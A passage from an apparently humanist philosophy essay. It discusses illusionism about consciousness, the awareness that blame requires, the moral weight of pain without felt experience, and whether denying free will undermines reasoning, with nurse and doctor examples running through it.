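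Derk Pereboom, who doubts that anyone deserves blame in the basic sense, has suggested something similar. Many philosophers think that nothing in a ripe tomato resembles the red we seem to see on its surface. Pereboom thinks it is an open possibility that introspection misrepresents experience in the same general way. This sounds much less believable than the claim about tomatoes, perhaps because we can check what we see with instruments and from other viewpoints, but can examine our own experience only through introspection. Someone could accept his doubts about experience without accepting his doubts about blame, or the reverse.

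The main argument for illusionism resembles one about UFOs. If we can fully explain why people report UFOs without supposing that any exist, the reports are no longer evidence for UFOs. Likewise, if brain science can fully explain why people insist that they have felt qualities, their insistence is no longer evidence for those qualities. This argument is strong against anyone who thinks felt qualities are non-physical. It is weaker against a materialist who says that the patient's felt pain simply *is* a process in his brain, because that process helps cause what he says. Frankish replies that a materialist who no longer thinks the feeling is private, indescribable and known infallibly has to say what is "felt" about the process. He suspects that nothing will be left except a process that the brain misdescribes, which is his own view.

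Nobody has yet explained in detail how a brain could create such a vivid illusion. Frankish calls this the *illusion problem* and presents illusionism as a research programme, not a finished theory. A humanist who follows the evidence is therefore free to reject illusionism, and some strict naturalists do. *Phenomenal Consciousness*, an exchange with Frankish on naturalism.org, argues that felt qualities are real, while granting that we do not yet understand how brain processes give rise to them.

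### Strawson's objection

Galen Strawson, who uses his Basic Argument to deny that anyone is ultimately responsible, thinks illusionism is absurd. A mirage only looks like water, but Strawson argues that nobody can seem to themselves to be in pain without being in pain, because that experience is itself painful. The American philosopher John Searle made the same point when he wrote that "where consciousness is concerned the existence of the appearance is the reality".

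Frankish answers that "seem" has two meanings. Seeming to be in pain can mean having an experience that feels like pain, and in that sense it does hurt. Illusionists instead mean that the patient's brain represents him as having a certain felt quality, and a representation can be false. Anyone who insists that the representation must itself have the felt quality is assuming that illusionism is wrong.

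This shows that illusionism does not contradict itself, but it does little to make the view believable, since most people are surer that they have felt pain than they are of any premise in a philosophical argument. The dispute therefore depends on how reliable that certainty is. Philosophers who trust it, such as David Chalmers, say that we are directly *acquainted* with our experiences, with no process in between that could go wrong. Frankish objects that a person who thinks about her pain, remembers it or tells a doctor about it has to represent it, and she could represent it wrongly. Even if direct acquaintance is infallible, what she thinks or says about her pain could still be mistaken.

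Strawson also objects on moral grounds. He calls the illusionists' position "the Denial" and writes that "there is no suffering if the Denial is true", despite disease, slavery, torture and genocide. Frankish calls this uncharitable. Biologists in the twentieth century denied that life depends on a special vital force, but they did not deny that people are alive. Likewise, illusionists accept that the patient screams, dreads the next wave and would give almost anything for it to end.

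Strawson replies that Dennett keeps the word "consciousness" but reverses its meaning. Sam Harris made the same objection to Dennett's use of "free will". A reviewer in The Philosopher goes further and counts calling consciousness, selfhood and free will illusions as a form of anti-humanism. But a humanist can ask what responsibility requires, and whether illusionists deny that those things exist, without deciding whose use of the word is correct.

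### The awareness that blame requires

After the injection, the ward manager will ask whether the nurse knew the rule and whether it crossed her mind that the dose might be wrong, but not what it was like for her to see the prescription chart. His questions are about *access consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block's term for having information available for reasoning and for controlling speech and action. In this sense, the nurse is aware that the dose is unchecked if she can mention this fact, worry about it, weigh it against her wish to go home, and turn back because of it.

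The philosopher Neil Levy holds that a person is directly responsible for an act only if she is aware of the facts that give it its moral character. For the nurse, these are roughly that she has not checked the dose and that a wrong dose could hurt someone. The facts have to be available to her, but she doesn't have to be saying them to herself as she walks out, or to think of what she is doing as wrong.

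Levy's reason is that awareness makes information available throughout a person's mind, so she can test a plan against everything else she knows and cares about. If the plan survives, we learn something about her as a whole. Information she is not aware of can still guide her behaviour, but it usually does so narrowly, by setting off a habit or tipping a judgement before she can check it against the rest of what she knows and cares about.

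The case of Kenneth Parks is the best-known test of the thesis. One night in 1987, Parks drove from his home in Ontario to his wife's parents' house, where he killed her mother and badly injured her father. He then drove to a police station. He said he had been asleep, and medical witnesses supported him. The jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in 1992.

If Parks was asleep, he was taking in enough information to steer a car, but he seems to have been unable to connect it with the rest of what he knew, such as who the woman was and that he had no wish to hurt her. Levy's thesis therefore implies that he should be excused, and most people would agree. The case also shows why blame does not depend on felt experience. Parks may have felt nothing that night, or he may have felt terror, as people do in nightmares. Terror would not have made him responsible,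 because a dreamer can feel a lot while barely understanding what he is doing. The verdict does depend on his having been asleep, though, which nobody could confirm afterward.

Implicit bias is a harder case. An employer sincerely believes that she chooses staff on merit, but a foreign-sounding name lowers her opinion of an application without her noticing. She is aware that she is rejecting the applicant, but not that the name made the difference, which is what makes the rejection unfair. On Levy's thesis, she is not directly to blame for discriminating. She may be to blame for doing nothing earlier to guard against such biases, if she knew they were common.

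Many people will find this too lenient, since the applicant loses the job either way. One reply is that the bias belongs to the employer as much as her considered opinions do, so the unfair choice reveals something about her. This claim about attributability may be correct, but it is less clear that she deserves to suffer for an influence she would have rejected if she had noticed it. She can still owe the applicant an apology and a second look, and her company can remove names from the forms.

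Forgetting raises a similar problem. Suppose the nurse meant to check the dose but forgot. Levy would look for an earlier moment when she knowingly took a risk, perhaps by ignoring a reminder. If there was none, he would not blame her for the lapse itself. The American philosopher Angela Smith disagrees. She argues that if someone forgets a close friend's birthday, the friend can reasonably take it as a sign of how little the friendship matters to them, and can ask them to answer for it. Forgetting does sometimes reflect indifference, but it is poor evidence of it, since even devoted parents have accidentally left babies in hot cars. The ward manager has every reason to ask the nurse how she came to forget, but he should not assume that the lapse reveals her values.

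Matt King and Peter Carruthers object to the idea that responsibility requires conscious attitudes, such as judgements and decisions. They argue that people may never be conscious of their attitudes. On this view, we are conscious only of sights, sounds, feelings and the words we say silently to ourselves. We work out what we think and what we have decided from these, quickly and without noticing. If so, a theory that counts only conscious decisions would excuse everyone for everything. King and Carruthers conclude that a good theory of responsibility should not depend on the existence of conscious attitudes.

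This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the nurse has to be conscious of her decision *as* a decision. Levy requires only that she be aware of facts about the injection, not of her own state of mind. King and Carruthers could reply that being aware of a fact is itself a judgement, and so is not conscious either. But that dispute would largely be about which processes to call "conscious". Whatever we call them, a nurse who can use the fact that the dose is unchecked, both in deciding what to do and in explaining it afterwards, differs from a nurse who cannot.

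Illusionists accept that difference. Frankish accepts access consciousness and denies only that there is also phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. If he is right, the nurse was still aware of the rule, Parks still was not aware of what he was doing, and the ward manager can still ask his questions.

If eliminative materialism is right and there are no beliefs, desires or intentions, then it is false that the nurse knew the rule, wanted to leave early and chose to skip the check. It would also be false that a nurse meant to poison the patient, even in a case people would now call deliberate. People could no longer tell murder from accident by asking what the person believed and wanted, as they do now.

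How much damage this would do depends on what replaces the old vocabulary. Future brain scientists might stop using the word "belief" but still distinguish a brain that had taken in the rule and could act on it from one that had not. The ward manager would then have to learn some new terms but could go on much as before. Responsibility would be in real danger only if scientists found no such distinction, so that "she knew" and "she had no idea" described no difference between people. The success of everyday predictions that rely on this distinction is good evidence that it will survive in some form.

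### Whether the patient's pain still matters

The patient is a bigger problem for illusionists. People usually say that hurting him is wrong because of how it feels. Malik, in New Humanist, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's claim that the concept of sentience "underlies our certainty that torture is wrong". Surgeons use anaesthetics to prevent felt pain and do not worry much about whether some unfelt counterpart continues in the brain. If no one has ever felt anything in the phenomenal sense, it is hard to say why a painful mistake is worse than a painless one, or why the nurse had such a strong duty to avoid it.

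The philosopher François Kammerer takes this problem more seriously than most, although he is an illusionist himself. In *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, he imagines a man called Piotr with a rare disease. Every night Piotr wakes and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. By morning he has forgotten it, and it leaves no trace in his mind or behaviour. Almost everyone will agree that this hour is terrible, and since it has no lasting effects, it seems terrible because of how it feels.

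Now imagine a twin of Piotr who matches him in every physical respect but has no felt experience. For an hour each night the twin desperately wants his condition to stop and judges it to be unbearable, but there is nothing it is like to be him. According to illusionists, every person who has ever been in pain was like the twin. Kammerer sees three ways for them to respond:

- **Nihilist.** Only felt experience could make anything good or bad. There isn't any, so nothing is good or bad.
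- **Moderate.** Felt pain would be bad if it existed, but other things are bad too, including what the twin goes through. Pain as it really is matters, though less than people think.
- **Conservative.** The felt quality was never what made pain bad. Pain is exactly as bad as it always was, for some other reason, such as that the person wants it to stop.

The conservative response is the most comfortable, and Kammerer tests it with a third character, Andrei. Andrei is physically identical to Piotr, so he has the same desperate wish for the hour to end, at least if a wish is defined by what it does. But he feels bliss. If a frustrated wish is what makes pain bad, Andrei's nights are as bad as Piotr's, which is very hard to accept.

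However, Andrei's case is so strange that our reactions to it may be unreliable. We have to imagine a man who is blissful yet judges that he is in agony, and it is easy to imagine a happy man instead. Kammerer suggests that people may misjudge such cases because they cannot stop believing, deep down, that real pain has a felt quality. He calls this the conservative's best defence, but he is not convinced by it and leans towards the moderate response.

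On the moderate view, pain is less bad than we thought, and so are torture and factory farming. Kammerer considers whether illusionists could reduce the value of everything in proportion, so that a severe pain would still be worse than a mild one by the same ratio and most choices would not change. This works only if experience alone has value in itself. If freedom or knowledge is also valuable in itself, its value stays the same, and preventing pain becomes less important by comparison, which few humanists would welcome.

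### Ethics without sentience

*Sentience* is the capacity for felt experience, and many philosophers think it determines which creatures matter morally. In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer gives two arguments that it probably does not. This time he is also arguing against ordinary materialists, who believe in felt experience but think it is a physical process that introspection misdescribes.

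One loss would be in how we justify the belief that pain is bad. We are unsure whether many things are good or bad, but pain seems obviously bad as soon as we attend to it. If introspection is wrong about the nature of pain, though, we have less reason to trust it about whether pain is bad. That belief might still be true, but it would need support like any other moral belief.

The other is about borderline cases. Suppose scientists discover that felt experience in humans is the broadcasting of information across the brain, so that many systems can use it at once. In humans this process involves the cortex. Octopuses have no cortex, but suppose they broadcast information in a partly similar way. If feeling were something extra, there would be a fact about whether octopuses had it. If "feeling" is only another name for the human process, there may be no fact beyond how similar the octopus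 process is, and people will have to decide whether to apply the word. Kammerer thinks an animal's moral status cannot depend on a decision about how to use a word.

Kammerer proposes to start from desires instead. When an animal is in pain, it usually wants the pain to stop, and it is bad for the animal when the pain continues. A desire is a state that functions, roughly, to move a creature to bring something about, so scientists can look for desires by watching what animals will work for or avoid. Desires also vary in complexity, from whatever steers a bacterium towards food to a person's lifelong care for someone else, and Kammerer expects the more complex ones to matter more. On this account, the nurse has a reason to check the dose, because a wrong one may put the patient in a state he desperately wants to escape.

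In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, the philosopher Leonard Dung defends the more usual view against both arguments. Introspection may wrongly present pain as non-physical, but people are good at telling pain from the smell of hot chocolate. The judgement that pain is bad is not a claim about physics, so Dung counts it among the things introspection gets right. As for borderline cases, he thinks our concept of consciousness contains enough information about what consciousness does to settle which process the concept refers to.

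Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, replies to the second point with a story about identical twins, Elias and Ernest, who both introduce themselves to him as Bob and never appear together. He is sure that Bob is one particular man, but that does not make "Bob" the name of one twin rather than the other. In the same way, our idea of consciousness may fit both a pattern of broadcasting and a type of activity in the cortex, and our being sure that it is one definite thing does not make the idea refer to one rather than the other.

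Kammerer compares trust in introspection to trust in the Bible. A reader who finds an error in the Bible need not change her mind about much if she took it to be a mixture of history and legend, but if she took every word to be infallible, she has lost the reason for her confidence. He thinks most people's confidence that felt pain is especially bad is like the second reader's. He also says that Dung defends too weak a claim, that felt experience sometimes matters, when the disputed view is that it matters in a way that nothing similar does.

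Kammerer has the stronger argument about certainty. But few moral beliefs are beyond doubt, and people still act on them. The nurse needs only a good reason to think that agony is bad for her patient. The argument from justification also threatens Kammerer's own proposal, because someone can ask how we know that a frustrated desire is bad. He suggests in his earlier paper that we may learn this through empathy with others, but he is not sure this will work, and he expects the question of justification to be the hardest part of the problem for illusionists.

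Theories of welfare usually explain what makes someone's life go better or worse, such as pleasure, satisfied desires or knowledge. In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, Lee (2025) asks the more basic question of what makes something able to have a life that goes well or badly at all, and answers that it is the capacity for consciousness. We can sensibly ask whether one person is better off than another, but it sounds like a mistake to ask whether a houseplant has a life worth living, or whether you are doing better than McDonald's.

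The examples challenge a view that finds simple desires in bacteria, but they don't show that *felt* experience is what's missing. A houseplant also lacks access consciousness and has no idea that anything is happening to it. Lee takes no side on what consciousness is and thinks the account is plausible on any theory of it. But an illusionist who took the account literally would have to say that nobody has ever been better or worse off. She would do better to say that Lee has noticed something important about awareness but described it in the wrong terms.

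In *Consciousness Ain't All That*, Levy (2024) argues that we should take seriously the view that a creature's moral importance depends on what its mind can do. He allows that felt experience may be enough to give a creature some moral value, but thinks it may not be necessary and may add relatively little. Frankish is more optimistic and thinks illusionism would make ethical decisions easier and extend our concern to more creatures, because we could study how things affect them instead of guessing at a private inner world.

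Anaesthesia is a difficulty for all these proposals. If pain is bad because it frustrates a desire, and some part of an anaesthetised brain still registers damage and prepares to withdraw from it, then the operation might still be bad for the patient. Carruthers accepts something close to this, and holds that unconscious pain is not very different from conscious pain as a harm. An illusionist who wants to keep the usual view can say that pain matters when it takes over the whole person, so that he can't think about anything else, dreads the next minute and would beg for it to stop. Anaesthesia prevents all this. Kammerer would still ask why a desire that reaches the whole mind should count for much more than one that doesn't. A reasonable answer is that a desire belongs to the patient, rather than just to some part of his nervous system, only when it reaches his whole mind.

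## Whether denying free will undermines reason

A humanist who concludes from the evidence that nobody has free will may seem to lose more than free will. Following the evidence means believing things for good reasons, and some philosophers argue that only a free person can do that. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If determinism is true, earlier causes fix every belief anyone holds, including the belief that determinism is true.
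2. If earlier causes fix a belief, nobody holds it for good reasons.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody believes in determinism for good reasons.

Even if this argument succeeds, determinism could still be true. In *Free Will and Epistemology* (2019), a special issue of the European Journal of Analytic Philosophy, Simon-Pierre Chevarie-Cossette imagines a student called Tommy who one day comes to believe that he will acquire no justified beliefs that day. Tommy may be right, but if he is, he has no justification for thinking so. Chevarie-Cossette calls such a belief *self-defeating*. A determinist in Tommy's position could not claim to have evidence for her view, and evidence is usually her main reason for expecting others to agree.

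The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which philosophers have defended in three ways. Some say that physical causes leave no room for reasons. Others say that we can criticise or approve of a belief only if the person could have believed otherwise. Still others say that nobody can weigh options without assuming that more than one is open.

### Atoms and arguments

The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane, a committed atheist, gave the best-known modern statement of the worry that physical causes undermine reason. In a 1927 passage that *Haldane vs. Haldane* (2023) reproduces, he says that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determine his thoughts, his beliefs could be "sound chemically" without being logically sound. He would then have no reason to trust any of them, including the belief that his brain consists of atoms.

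In *Why I am a Materialist*, Haldane (1940) recalls treating his own body as a chemical system in the laboratory. Knowing how dogs react to hydrochloric acid, he predicted that eating ammonium chloride would make him more acidic, and confirmed this by eating some. Outside the laboratory, however, he was a reluctant idealist who believed that mind comes before matter. He could not see what would guarantee logical thinking in a brain that merely obeyed chemical laws. By 1940, the writings of Engels and Lenin and recent science had made him a materialist, and he thought of minds as brain processes that the rest of the world acts on. He does not explain in the essay what was wrong with his old argument.

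He did that in 1954 in "I Repent an Error", an article in the Literary Guide, the rationalist magazine that later became New Humanist. He answered that a computer obeys the laws of physics and also follows the laws of logic.

When you enter 7 × 8 into a pocket calculator, electrical events inside it cause it to display 56. A faulty calculator that displays 54 obeys the same laws of physics, so we cannot tell whether an answer is right from the fact that physical laws fix it. Whether it is right depends on how the calculator's parts are organised, and good organisation makes the calculator reliable *because* each step determines the next.

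The Christian writer C. S. Lewis used Haldane's passage in *Miracles* (Lewis, 1947), a book arguing that nature is not all there is. The chapter was called "The Self-Contradiction of the Naturalist", and its rule was that no thought is valid if irrational causes can fully explain it. The Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe criticised the chapter at the Oxford Socratic Club in February 1948. Smilde (2011), in *What Lewis really did to Miracles*, reports that she agreed with Lewis in rejecting naturalism but thought his argument against it was bad.

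Anscombe objected that Lewis had confused *irrational* causes with *non-rational* ones. If we learn that paranoia made a man believe his neighbours are spying on him, we have a reason to distrust the belief, because paranoia often produces false beliefs. Learning only that brain cells produced it gives us no such reason, because brain cells produce his true beliefs too. Ebadi and Emdadi Masuleh, in *Critical Reread of a Debate*, list this objection as one of her three basic criticisms, along with the threat of scepticism and Lewis's failure to distinguish between types of "full" explanation.

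The word "because" can introduce either a cause of a belief or a reason that supports it. Suppose a doctor sees a pale patch on a scan of a patient's lungs and concludes that he has pneumonia. To explain why the doctor believes this, a neuroscientist might describe what happened in her visual system, while the doctor would describe the patch and what such patches usually mean. The neuroscientist could list every cause of the belief without saying whether the scan supports the diagnosis. Both explanations can be correct, because they answer different questions.

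Lewis rewrote much of the chapter for the 1960 edition in response to the criticism. He now distinguished the two senses of "because" and asked how they could be connected. If causes alone are enough to produce a belief, what do the grounds contribute? In a passage quoted in *The Second Edition of Miracles* (2013), he argued that ringing in the ears is not hearing if something other than a noise in the outside world, such as a bad cold, fully explains it. Likewise, a belief is not knowledge if something other than the fact known fully explains it. Anscombe thought the new version went deeper, and in 1981 she wrote that nobody had yet explained how the grounds for a belief are connected with its actually occurring.

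Lewis's comparison helps the determinist, however. The doctor's belief is like hearing because the patient's infection helped produce it. The infection made the patch she saw on the scan, and years of training had prepared her brain to respond to such patches. These causes make her belief depend on the patient's condition. If the scan had shown healthy lungs, she would not have concluded that the patient had pneumonia. A colleague who diagnoses pneumonia in every patient because he has a fever himself is more like someone with tinnitus. His belief also has causes, but it does not depend on what is wrong with the patient.

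### Whether the doctor is more than a calculator

A defender of Haldane's first view can say that a calculator has no reasons. It doesn't understand numbers, and gets sums right only because people who did understand them designed it. The philosopher of science Karl Popper develops this reply in *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*, a dialogue between a physicalist and an opponent who believes that mind and body interact. The physicalist answers that natural selection, experience and schooling shaped our brains much as engineers shape a computer. This is plausible for the doctor, who learned to read scans partly by finding out later which of her guesses were wrong.

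A doctor who makes a diagnosis from a patch on a scan differs from a calculator. She can point to the patch and say why it matters. She can wonder whether an old scar would look the same, ask for last year's scan, and withdraw the diagnosis if the patch was there then. A calculator can do none of this, so it shows only that a deterministic process can reach the truth reliably, not that such a process can grasp a reason.

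But nothing in the doctor's extra abilities seems to require determinism to be false. Each consists in responding to further evidence, including evidence about her own reliability. The claim that grasping a reason also takes a conscious insight that no physical process could provide is an objection to materialism, and it would apply equally to a brain that worked partly by chance. An undetermined gap between seeing the evidence and forming the belief would not improve her reasoning. If she might just as easily have decided that the lungs were clear, given the same scan and the same thoughts about it, her diagnosis would be unreliable.

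In another argument from Popper's dialogue, the physicalist's opponent says that a brain or computer that makes a logical mistake falls short of a standard of validity. Under this standard, an inference is valid if and only if no inference of the same form has true premises and a false conclusion. The standard can't be another brain or a logic textbook, since those may contain mistakes too. It is abstract, and two computers built from quite different parts can both meet it. The physicalist suggests that "valid" might just mean "useful for survival". His opponent replies that a valid inference can lead from a useful theory to a useless truth such as "1 = 1". Popper concludes that materialism may be true, but that materialists have no right to claim the support of rational argument.

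This is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks that everything is physical, including logic. But a determinist can accept abstract standards of logic, as she accepts numbers, and still hold that earlier events fix how well each person reasons. A physical brain might meet or miss a logical standard without the standard acting on it, just as a wheel can fail to be perfectly round even though no perfect circle acts on it. Popper does think abstract standards have physical effects, but even if he is right, it does not follow that anyone could have reasoned differently in exactly the same circumstances.

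The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas directed the argument at determinism itself. In *The Freedom of the Will* (1970), he says that if determinism were true, we should treat the determinist's arguments as conditioned reflexes rather than arguments. This comparison assumes too much. A dog that has learned to salivate at a bell will do so whether or not food is coming, but someone who usually accepts good arguments and rejects bad ones is responding to their quality, even if earlier causes made her that way.

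Lucas also drew on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It shows that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for basic arithmetic, and simple enough for a machine to apply, leaves some true statement about numbers unproved. Lucas argued that a machine is bound by such rules, whereas a mathematician can see that the unproved statement is true, so her mind cannot be a machine. The usual reply is that she can see this only if she knows that the rules are consistent. If her brain follows some enormously complicated set of rules, she has no way of knowing whether they are consistent. So Gödel's theorem does not rule out her being a machine that cannot prove everything about itself.

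### Where a sceptic does undermine herself

One argument against free will is vulnerable to this charge. Some sceptics say that physical events in the brain, *rather than* reasons, produce everything people do. This is close to the conclusion of Kim's exclusion argument. Chevarie-Cossette points out that if it is true of actions, it must be true of beliefs as well. The fact that wealth is very unequal can be a reason both to give to charity and to believe that one should. If brain events rather than such reasons produce people's actions, they also produce people's beliefs, and nobody believes in free will scepticism for a reason. He therefore advises sceptics to drop this argument. John Gray, who calls our acts the end points of unconscious responses, would have to explain why the same is not true of his own conclusions.

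Most philosophical sceptics do not need this argument. Under Galen Strawson's regress, the nurse who skipped the dose check can still have had reasons and acted on them. She lacks only ultimate responsibility for being the kind of person those reasons would move. One could run a similar regress for beliefs, since nobody is ultimately responsible for the kind of mind they have, but that would not make their beliefs irrational.

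Chevarie-Cossette explains the difference with a detective, Japp, who is investigating a murder. If Japp hasn't noticed an earring in the room, he can't rationally conclude from it that the killer is a woman. The evidence has to be his, in the sense that he is aware of it, but he doesn't have to be responsible for becoming aware of it or for having sharp eyes. Similarly, hospitals want doctors who read scans well, whether or not those doctors created their own talents. A sceptic can therefore hold that people believe and act for reasons of their own and still deny that they deserve blame.

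### Whether anyone could have believed otherwise

The Greek philosopher Epicurus gave the oldest surviving version of the charge. He said that someone who thinks everything happens by necessity can hardly find fault with a person who denies it, because on this view the denial also happens by necessity. Nadine Elzein and Tuomas Pernu, writing in the same journal issue as Chevarie-Cossette, remark that Epicurus doesn't make clear why an argument given by necessity could not be a good one.

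His remark is fair when applied to a determinist who has contempt for her opponents because they are wrong. But a determinist can criticize an argument without blaming the person who made it. A teacher can mark a sum wrong without thinking that the child could have got it right, and the correction may help the child do better next time.

Being able to believe otherwise is also probably not always an advantage. The American philosopher Susan Wolf argues in *Freedom Within Reason* (1990) that someone who cannot help seeing the right answer, because she understands why it is right, lacks nothing worth having, unlike someone who cannot see it. The power to reject the answer, given the same understanding, would only be a power to be unreasonable. Wolf also notes that a belief can be both caused and justified.

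The strongest modern defence of the argument from alternatives is Robert Lockie's book *Free Will and Epistemology* (2018), after which the journal issue is named. Lockie, in *How could we rationally suppose that we lack free will?*, gives a short statement of it. He thinks of justification as a matter of duty, so that a person's belief is justified if she has thought as she ought to. His argument, as Luca Zanetti sets it out, goes roughly like this:

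1. If determinism is true, no one can ever reason otherwise than she does.
2. A person is unjustified, in the sense that involves duty, only if she could have reasoned otherwise.
3. So if determinism is true, no one is ever unjustified in this sense.
4. If no one is ever unjustified in this sense, no one is ever justified in it either.
5. So if determinism is true, no one is justified in believing it.

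Lockie argues that people can control how they inquire, though he does not claim that they choose their beliefs directly. In his example, a lazy detective running a murder inquiry fails to seal the crime scene, contaminates the DNA evidence and barely reads the witness statements, and then sincerely believes that a certain suspect did it. By then he may be unable to believe anything else, but he could have controlled how he conducted the inquiry. Lockie cites research on "executive" thinking, which is slow, effortful and mostly conscious, to argue that people have a good deal of this kind of control.

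The example shows convincingly that self-control is important, but less clearly that it requires determinism to be false. A detective whose actions were determined could also check his work, resist a tempting conclusion and go back for another statement. A compatibilist will therefore reject the first premise, or say that justification does not require the ability the premise denies.

Elzein and Pernu grant Lockie that determinism takes away the ability to do otherwise and that people can have a duty to do only what they are able to do. They argue that these assumptions imply only that a determinist has no duty to believe anything other than determinism, which she can accept. To show that her belief in determinism is unjustified, Lockie needs the further principle that people can have a duty to do something only if they are able *not* to do it.

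That principle is hard to accept. You probably can't hold your hand in a flame for five minutes, but it is still true that you ought not to. Similarly, being unable to doubt that 1 + 1 = 2 doesn't weaken your grounds for believing it. "Ought" seems to imply "can" because it is unreasonable to demand the impossible, but demanding something that a person was bound to do anyway isn't unreasonable in the same way.

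Lockie replies in his fourth premise that if nothing could ever count as irrational, we could no longer understand "rational" either, just as someone who could make no sense of a thing's not being red could not use the word "red". Elzein and Pernu answer that a determinist can still imagine people having duties they fail to meet. She may not even need to imagine this, because beliefs differ in how well they are supported. Whether or not the detective could have done better, his evidence was contaminated and his notes were incomplete, so his belief was badly supported, while the doctor's was well supported. This difference is enough to give "justified" a meaning, though perhaps not the meaning Lockie prefers.

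Lockie thinks that nobody can consistently give up the notion of duty in thinking, because a determinist who tells us to abandon it is saying that we *ought* to. Zanetti tests this claim by asking what a person commits herself to when she makes a judgement. It would be very odd to say "The butler did it, and I have no evidence that he did." It is not odd in the same way to say "The butler did it, I have excellent evidence, and I was careful, but I had no *obligation* to be careful." Zanetti compares this to an archer, who can aim at the centre of the target without thinking that she has a duty to. So someone who asserts determinism is committed to having good evidence for it, and recommends it to others as correct, but does not have to believe in duties in thinking.

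The argument from alternatives has some force against sceptics. Chevarie-Cossette thinks that those who say we can never do otherwise must give up the principle that "ought" implies "can". If they keep it, they seem to have to deny that we have any obligation to think well, and with that the difference between rational and irrational belief. Giving up the principle seems reasonable, at least for belief. He borrows the example of a man in a tinfoil hat who can't stop believing contradictions. The man is plainly irrational, although it may be wrong to blame him. Chevarie-Cossette is reluctant to give up the principle only for belief, because he doubts that duties of thought and moral duties differ in this respect.

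Even if Lockie's argument succeeded, it might not establish what most defenders of free will hope to show. Zanetti points out that people might be unable to reason without assuming that they are free, even if all the evidence indicated that they are not. We would then be unable to stop relying on a false belief.

### Why champions of science might need free will

Some secular writers have also accused other secular writers of undermining reason by denying free will. In *Why Champions of Science and Reason Need Free Will*, an article in the Ayn Rand Institute's journal New Ideal, Bayer (2019) makes this charge against Sam Harris and Steven Pinker, who defend science and reason but criticise the idea of free will. Bayer follows the novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand in locating free will in the choice to think or not to think. Harris says he can't tell why he picks tea over coffee, and Bayer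 replies that free will lies mainly in deciding whether to face the facts, not in such choices.

Bayer's best example is Johannes Kepler, who tried dozens of times to save the idea that the planets move in circles before he accepted that their orbits are ellipses. Bayer argues that Kepler was objective because he chose the facts over a belief he cherished, and that objectivity is a value, which can guide only people who are able to choose or refuse it. Bayer also thinks that no experiment could disprove free will, because the experiment would have to give us a reason to change our minds about whether we can change our minds.

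Determinists agree that people change their minds. Kepler is admirable because he eventually changed his in response to the observations, despite his attachment to circles. He would be no more objective if he could have clung to circles given exactly the same observations, honesty and effort. Malik's related claim that science presupposes a thinking subject is easier to accept, because it doesn't require the subject's thoughts to be undetermined.

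Bayer also says that there is no point in arguing with people unless they face real alternatives. Nobody would bother to argue if arguments made no difference, but they make a difference by affecting what people think. Someone who wants to persuade an audience should therefore hope that the audience's beliefs have causes, and that good arguments are among them.

### Deliberating without knowing the outcome

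Bayer's argument is more plausible when it concerns decisions about what to *do*. Immanuel Kant held that a rational being has to regard itself as free in order to act at all. Peter van Inwagen sharpens this idea with the example of a man in a room with two doors who believes one of them is locked but has no idea which. He can try a door, but he can't sensibly deliberate about which door to leave by. Van Inwagen concludes that a person who deliberates between two actions must believe she can do either. A determinist who deliberates would then contradict herself, because she believes only one action is possible.

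Derk Pereboom, himself a free will sceptic, replies that deliberation requires something less. On his account, a person can rationally deliberate between two actions if she meets roughly these conditions:

- **Openness.** She isn't certain which action she will take, and as far as she can tell, nothing she already regards as settled rules either of them out.
- **Efficacy.** She believes that if her deliberation led her to judge one of them best, she would normally do it for that reason.

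Suppose the doctor is deciding whether to order a second scan. Even if she is convinced that determinism is true, she can't infer from it which decision earlier events have fixed. She also believes that if she judges a second scan worth the radiation, she will order it. So she meets both conditions and has good reason to think carefully, because her thinking helps determine whether she orders the scan.

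The man in the room meets the first condition but not the second, because deciding on the left-hand door will not get him out if it is locked. This also answers the objection that a determinist is in the same position because she believes one of her two options is closed. The man's door is locked whatever he decides. The doctor may have only one possible decision given the whole past, but which one it is depends on how she weighs the reasons.

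Van Inwagen can still say that people who deliberate believe, as a matter of psychology, that both futures are open to them. He may be right, and then determinists would hold inconsistent beliefs whenever they make a decision, which is a reason to revise one of those beliefs. But this would not show which one to revise, and it would not affect the doctor's reasons for reading the first scan as she did.

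### Denying that there are beliefs

In a footnote, Bayer observes that Pinker himself argues that people who reject reason refute themselves as soon as they offer reasons for doing so. Bayer thinks the same argument works against those who reject free will. But determinists don't deny that there are reasons. Eliminative materialists are closer to Pinker's target, because they say that a mature brain science will have no place for beliefs, and people usually respond to a good reason by believing something.

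The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker accused eliminative materialists, who deny that beliefs exist, of "cognitive suicide". She argued that to assert something sincerely is to express a belief. If there are no beliefs, nobody has ever sincerely asserted anything, including that there are no beliefs. So if eliminative materialism is true, nobody can state it, let alone accept it for good reasons.

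Paul and Patricia Churchland answer with a parody about vitalism, the old theory that living things contain a special vital spirit. An imaginary vitalist argues that anyone who denies vital spirit refutes himself, because if the denial were true, the speaker would have no vital spirit, so he would be dead and couldn't assert anything. The vitalist assumes his own theory of what it is to be alive. The Churchlands say their critics likewise assume the everyday theory of what it is to assert something, which is the theory in dispute.

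The parody shows that eliminative materialism is not a contradiction. However, people who rejected vital spirit could still say what being alive was by pointing to animals that breathed, fed and reproduced, and they could begin to explain how chemistry made this possible. Eliminative materialists have no comparable account of what it would be to state a theory, support it or get it wrong in a world without beliefs. Paul Churchland concedes that nobody can deny our everyday psychology in its own terms without some tension. He says a new framework would remove the problem, and that "we need only construct it, and move in".

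In his preface to the journal issue, Lockie calls this "rather breezy". He asks how anyone could judge the new framework to be better than the old one when it is supposed to replace the standards for judging too. The Churchlands could reply that scientists have replaced basic ideas before, one piece at a time, and that a better theory of the brain might supply better standards as it developed. That may happen, but for now even people who accept eliminative materialism have to recommend it as the theory the evidence gives us most reason to believe.

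## Responsibility as the capacity to respond to reasons

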